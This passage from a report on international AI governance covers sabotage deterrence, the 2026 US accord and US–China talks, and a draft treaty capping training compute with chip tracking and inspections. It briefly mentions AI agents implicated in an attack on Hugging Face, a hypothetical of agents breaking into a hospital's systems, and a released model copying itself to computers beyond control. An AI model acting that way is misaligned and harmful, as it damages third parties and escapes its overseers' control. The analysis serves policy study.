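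A state would escalate its sabotage in steps, first spying on the project, then covertly interfering with its training runs, then openly launching cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and finally bombing the data centre. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make these steps clear in advance, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections. Alongside deterrence, they propose keeping chips and model weights from terrorists and investing in domestic chip production.

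The threat works only if the attacker can find and damage the target. An attacker could do both to Colossus 2, whose gas turbines stand in the open air, but could not have found the 2,048 chips that trained V3 by satellite, though spies might have found them. Deterrence is therefore most plausible against the world's biggest projects, and a better learning method would weaken it, along with every other measure that depends on projects being large. The threat also gives states a reason to hide their projects, put them underground or spread them over many sites.

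Even a visible AI project may give no clear sign that it has gone too far. A training run that will produce a decisive advantage is harder to recognize than a missile launch, because it looks much like one that will produce a better chatbot, and the same building may be serving millions of customers. A state that attacks too early starts a needless conflict, but if it waits, the model may already exist and have been copied elsewhere. Supporters of deterrence can reply that it also worked with uncertain limits for nuclear weapons, and that the uncertainty may make states more careful.

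Sabotage would also only delay an AI project, because the researchers would still have their knowledge and a rich state could rebuild its data centres. A year's delay could be valuable if the two sides used it to negotiate, but they would be negotiating just after one had attacked the other. A state with nuclear weapons might also retaliate with force, so a threat of sabotage is credible only if the state making it seems to fear the AI project more than the retaliation.

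### Leverage left unused in the United States

The US government has jurisdiction over most of the leading AI developers, so it could stop their training runs without sabotage or a trade deal. It has chosen not to use that power to set binding limits. President Trump repealed the requirement to report large training runs in 2025. In September 2026 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as Axios reported, and later that month he vowed never to "stifle" the technology, according to the Associated Press.

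On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

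An outside auditor could see much more than a satellite can, including test results and plans for future runs, but the accord gives nobody the power to halt a run if a company ignores the auditor. The rule on rented chips, issued seven weeks later, is binding and requires data centres to check who owns and controls their customers. So the government imposes duties on companies when a customer may be Chinese, but it has no comparable rule about what American developers train.

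The usual argument for this restraint is competition with China. A government may reasonably fear that binding limits at home would help a rival that accepts none. That fear is an argument for seeking an agreement with China, which could let both governments use the power they already have over their own companies.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start government talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). At their Washington summit in September, the leaders agreed to hold another round by November and to create a channel for discussing AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes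 that the White House gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

In November Bessent said that the US and China had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough. None of the announcements limits training runs or lets either country inspect the other's data centres. McGuire, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

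A warning channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate unless Washington explained quickly. To do that, Washington would have to know what had happened. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal requirement, and OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face.

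## A draft treaty that bans training above 10^24 FLOP

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would limit training runs, which goes much further than the US–China dialogue. The treaty is the fullest attempt so far to govern AI by relying on how visible training is. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could kill everyone. They want to halt progress towards it until researchers know how to control it, which they think could take decades.

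The United States and China would lead the coalition of member states. Both would sit on an Executive Council, where each could veto any decision. A technical body under the council would run the inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change a limit alone, but only for thirty days.

### The four limits

| Limit | Rule | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
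|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | No new model may take more training than this | 2 years |
| 10^23 FLOP | No further training of an existing model may exceed this | 73 days |
| 10^22 FLOP | Training above this needs approval and monitoring | 1 week |
| 16 H100s or equivalent | Any larger cluster must be in a declared, monitored site | |

The times assume 8-bit numbers and chips that achieve half their peak speed.

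Nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so Scher and colleagues chose a limit at which existing models seem safe and left some room for better methods. Training DeepSeek's V3, which was near the frontier in mid-2025, took about three times as much computation as the limit allows. Even training Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B, which took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would ban training above a fixed amount of computation, and the draft treaty is the strictest of those four. But 10^24 FLOP is the central estimate of what a human brain performs in thirty years, so the limit alone would not stop a method that learned as efficiently as a person.

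The lower limit for further training is meant to cover models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but they might stop large improvements to them. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours. At 20 to 30 per cent of the chips' peak speed, that comes to between 1.0 and 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just over the limit. Improvements that need less computing power would remain possible. Distilling R1 into a 14-billion-parameter model took about 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP, a thirtieth of the amount that would need approval.

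Scher and colleagues set the approval limit at 10^22 FLOP because models of that size have so far appeared harmless and a hobbyist would not exceed it by accident. To train a model above that limit, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body would use tests of the resulting models to learn what a given amount of compute can achieve, and could then adjust the limits. *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered biology texts, would have needed this approval because each of its models took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

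The limit of 16 chips is a compromise. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so very few private individuals own that many. A banned run on 16 H100s would take two years. A lower limit would make it take even longer, but inspectors would have to find smaller clusters, and Scher and colleagues already expect difficulty finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips.

### Why the draft also limits research

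Limits on chips would soon stop preventing dangerous training if training methods kept improving. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^25 FLOP to train when the treaty takes effect. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the low end of current estimates, it drops below the 10^24 limit after about two years. After about four years, 16 unregistered H100s could do the training in a hundred days. If the requirement falls sixteenfold a year, it reaches these two points after about 10 months and 18 months.

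The coalition could keep lowering its limits, but eventually it would have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong. They also worry about sudden jumps in algorithmic efficiency, citing an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, or about two years of ordinary progress. They expect that much better methods remain to be found, since people learn from much less data than current models do.

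The draft would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training outside monitored sites, on making AI chips and on designing more efficient ones. The limits on training methods would slow the decline in how much compute a given capability needs, and the limits on chip design would slow the growth in how much compute a group can buy or hide. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal unless it made AI more capable in general.

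To check this, governments would have to monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier models. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. There is a precedent for offering scientists other work as well as threatening penalties. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects so that they would not sell their skills.

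Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers working on a different kind of AI with common hardware would be hard to detect, which is the case Byrnes expects. His ten H100s are below the registration limit, so only the research rules would apply, and officials would have to find the researchers by means other than tracking chips.

### Finding the chips

New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip and its memory from the factory to a declared data centre. If they could not monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty.

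Existing chips are harder to find. Owners would have to declare them, and officials would check the declarations against sales records, satellite images and electricity use. They would also interview the technicians who build and cool data centres. Owners of small clusters could sell their chips to the government or move them to a monitored site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues plan to monitor clusters of more than 10,000 H100s from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The rest would take two years, although the treaty text allows only 120 days. Since most chips are in a few large sites, the early steps would cover most of the world's AI computing power.

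But the absolute number of chips that inspectors miss is what matters for the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips may have no traceable owner. A thousand of them could perform 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, in a building that a satellite survey would probably miss. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. Controlling new chips and monitoring known sites should remain workable for longer.

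A member that suspected a hidden site could ask for a "challenge inspection". The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would have to agree unanimously, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that other states could treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The United States and China would also continue their own spying, and members would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum.

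Training spread over many small sites may weaken the scheme. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends countering such training with whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on the memory and computing power of clusters.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who have found a data centre still need to know whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check, which they call layers. Any one of them could in principle be enough to verify compliance if states implemented it fully.

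| Layer | How it works | What exists and what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip records traces of its own activity | Simple versions are common, but secure ones need new designs and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Devices intercept the data passing between chips and compare them with the declared work | Needs suitable devices and trusted computers to analyse the data |
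| Sensors | Inspectors measure power use and repeat parts of the declared work | Needs better estimates of how much power each job should use, and tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Could start soon, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon, but people can lie |
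| Intelligence agencies | States spy on one another | Already exists, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

The layers that rely on people are therefore closest to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until there has been substantial research and testing. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but their working paper has not been peer reviewed. It also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so its optimistic findings don't apply to a cluster of 17 chips.

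*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise finds that the devices a treaty needs most are the least developed. It cites an estimate that a secure operation counter inside each chip would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. Software can already recognise AI training from a data centre's power and network use with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

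Scher and colleagues would start with cruder methods. Inspectors would have continuous access to the sites, helped by cameras and power meters. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference does. If inspectors still could not tell what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off. This would work without new technology, but the owner and its customers would lose the use of the chips.

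The draft lets people run existing models because, in August 2025, it was not clear that they could help much in creating superintelligence. Closed models have improved a lot since then. If one of them could do much of an AI researcher's work, inspectors would have to examine what people ask it to do. Scher and colleagues don't know how difficult that would be.

### How far chips resemble uranium

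Much of the draft comes from arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Under the START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their strategic weapons were and shared most of the data from missile tests, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. For thirteen years, an earlier treaty on medium-range missiles let inspectors stationed outside former missile factories weigh and sometimes X-ray departing vehicles.

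Chips resemble nuclear material in ways that make such methods useful. Both are physical goods that come from a small number of large plants, and a state can declare, count and seal them. Both also have peaceful uses, so a treaty can offer access in return for inspections. The precedents show that bitter rivals can accept intrusive checks. Scher and colleagues caution that this does not prove the same checks would work for AI.

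The comparison with nuclear treaties fails where results depend more on methods than on material. Nuclear treaties can set fixed limits because the amount of uranium in a bomb depends largely on physics, and a limit on missiles means much the same ten years later. But as long as research continues, 10^24 FLOP produces a better model every year, so an AI treaty has to keep lowering its limit or restrict the research.

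Another difference is that a trained model can be copied, unlike the uranium in a bomb. Inspectors can watch a missile being cut up, but a model's owner can't prove that every copy is gone, so an AI treaty has to prevent dangerous models from being trained. A chip also looks the same whether it is training a model or answering questions, whereas inspectors at a factory gate could recognise a missile by its size.

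Finally, the nuclear system has survived several failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea built them after leaving it. Scher and colleagues think a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so they want a treaty that never fails. Arms control is a discouraging precedent by that standard, though a treaty that only delayed superintelligence would still give researchers more time.

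### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, one of the draft's four authors, asks in *The Closing Window* whether governments could still impose such a system if they decided to later. Barnett identifies fifteen developments that would make this harder and judges how easily governments could reverse each.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI or greater gains from inference; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of a model that can operate without people |
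| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; training spread over many sites; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes such as a war between the United States and China |
| Reversible | Ways to deceive chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to accept inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

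The ratings are Barnett's own judgement, but the pattern makes sense. All five developments in the top row involve knowledge or software, which people can keep and copy. Chips, by contrast, wear out within years, and a government that refuses inspections today may accept them after a frightening accident. A release could be especially hard to undo if the model could find computers and copy itself to them. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet as responses, and doubts that even these would be enough.

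Barnett recommends measures that would cost relatively little now, such as requiring new chips to report their location, steering small buyers towards rented chips and keeping chip-making machines out of countries unlikely to cooperate. He also wants companies to report their models' capabilities, and the United States and China to share the locations of large data centres. These steps would help a future treaty find chips and warn governments of danger, but they would not slow algorithmic progress, so dangerous models could still end up needing too few chips for governments to control. He wants governments to act early because, he says, nobody can identify the point of no return in advance.

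### Objections and replies

Under the treaty, countries would give up the benefits of better models, investors who had bet on progress would lose money, and the United States would lose its technological lead. Scher and colleagues accept these losses. They argue that people could still use existing AI, and that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, a risk that no other industry would be allowed to take. Their argument is much weaker if the risk is much smaller, or if companies can learn to control stronger systems as they build them.

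Scher and colleagues oppose waiting until the danger is clearer, as some critics would prefer. They argue that a warning may come too late, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training. Their argument is stronger because open-weight models catch up after only a short delay.

Inspections could expose trade secrets and military information. The draft would allow fewer visits and more automated checks at sensitive sites, and would bar inspectors from removing data. But rivals would most suspect cheating at military sites. Scher and colleagues admit that different rules for different sites could seem unfair and weaken the agreement.

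A system that tracks chips and researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is worse, because a superintelligence might give permanent power to whoever controlled it, possibly as few as one to ten people. This is a good answer if superintelligence is close, but if it is far off, the treaty would create the surveillance long before it prevented anything. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement and checking only large-scale computing. The draft's 16-chip limit would cover much smaller computing too.

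The concentration of power is clearest in the rules on force. The treaty would allow a member to sabotage or bomb a data centre as a last resort, even in a country that never signed, and other members would have agreed not to retaliate. The attacker would have to explain its aim publicly and stop once the threat was gone. The Executive Council would review the attack, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

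Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea and defend it here only as necessary. They point out that since 1946 American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even in private. But the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a publication from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. Scher and colleagues also cite the export rules that restricted encryption until 1996, but this example is less encouraging because the effort to restrict RSA failed. AI methods are already widely known, so the draft could at most keep new ones from spreading.

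The most immediate objection is that the major powers would refuse. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. They suggest starting with hotlines and shared information, then adding advance notice of large training runs, and setting binding limits only later. The planned US–China incident channel would fit the early stages. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would catch up in perhaps two years.

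A member could also leave the treaty. It would first have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, but North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how little such rules can constrain a determined state. A country that kept 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would give other countries perhaps a decade's warning. Scher and colleagues decided against this because people would lose the AI services they already use, and governments would have less reason to join.
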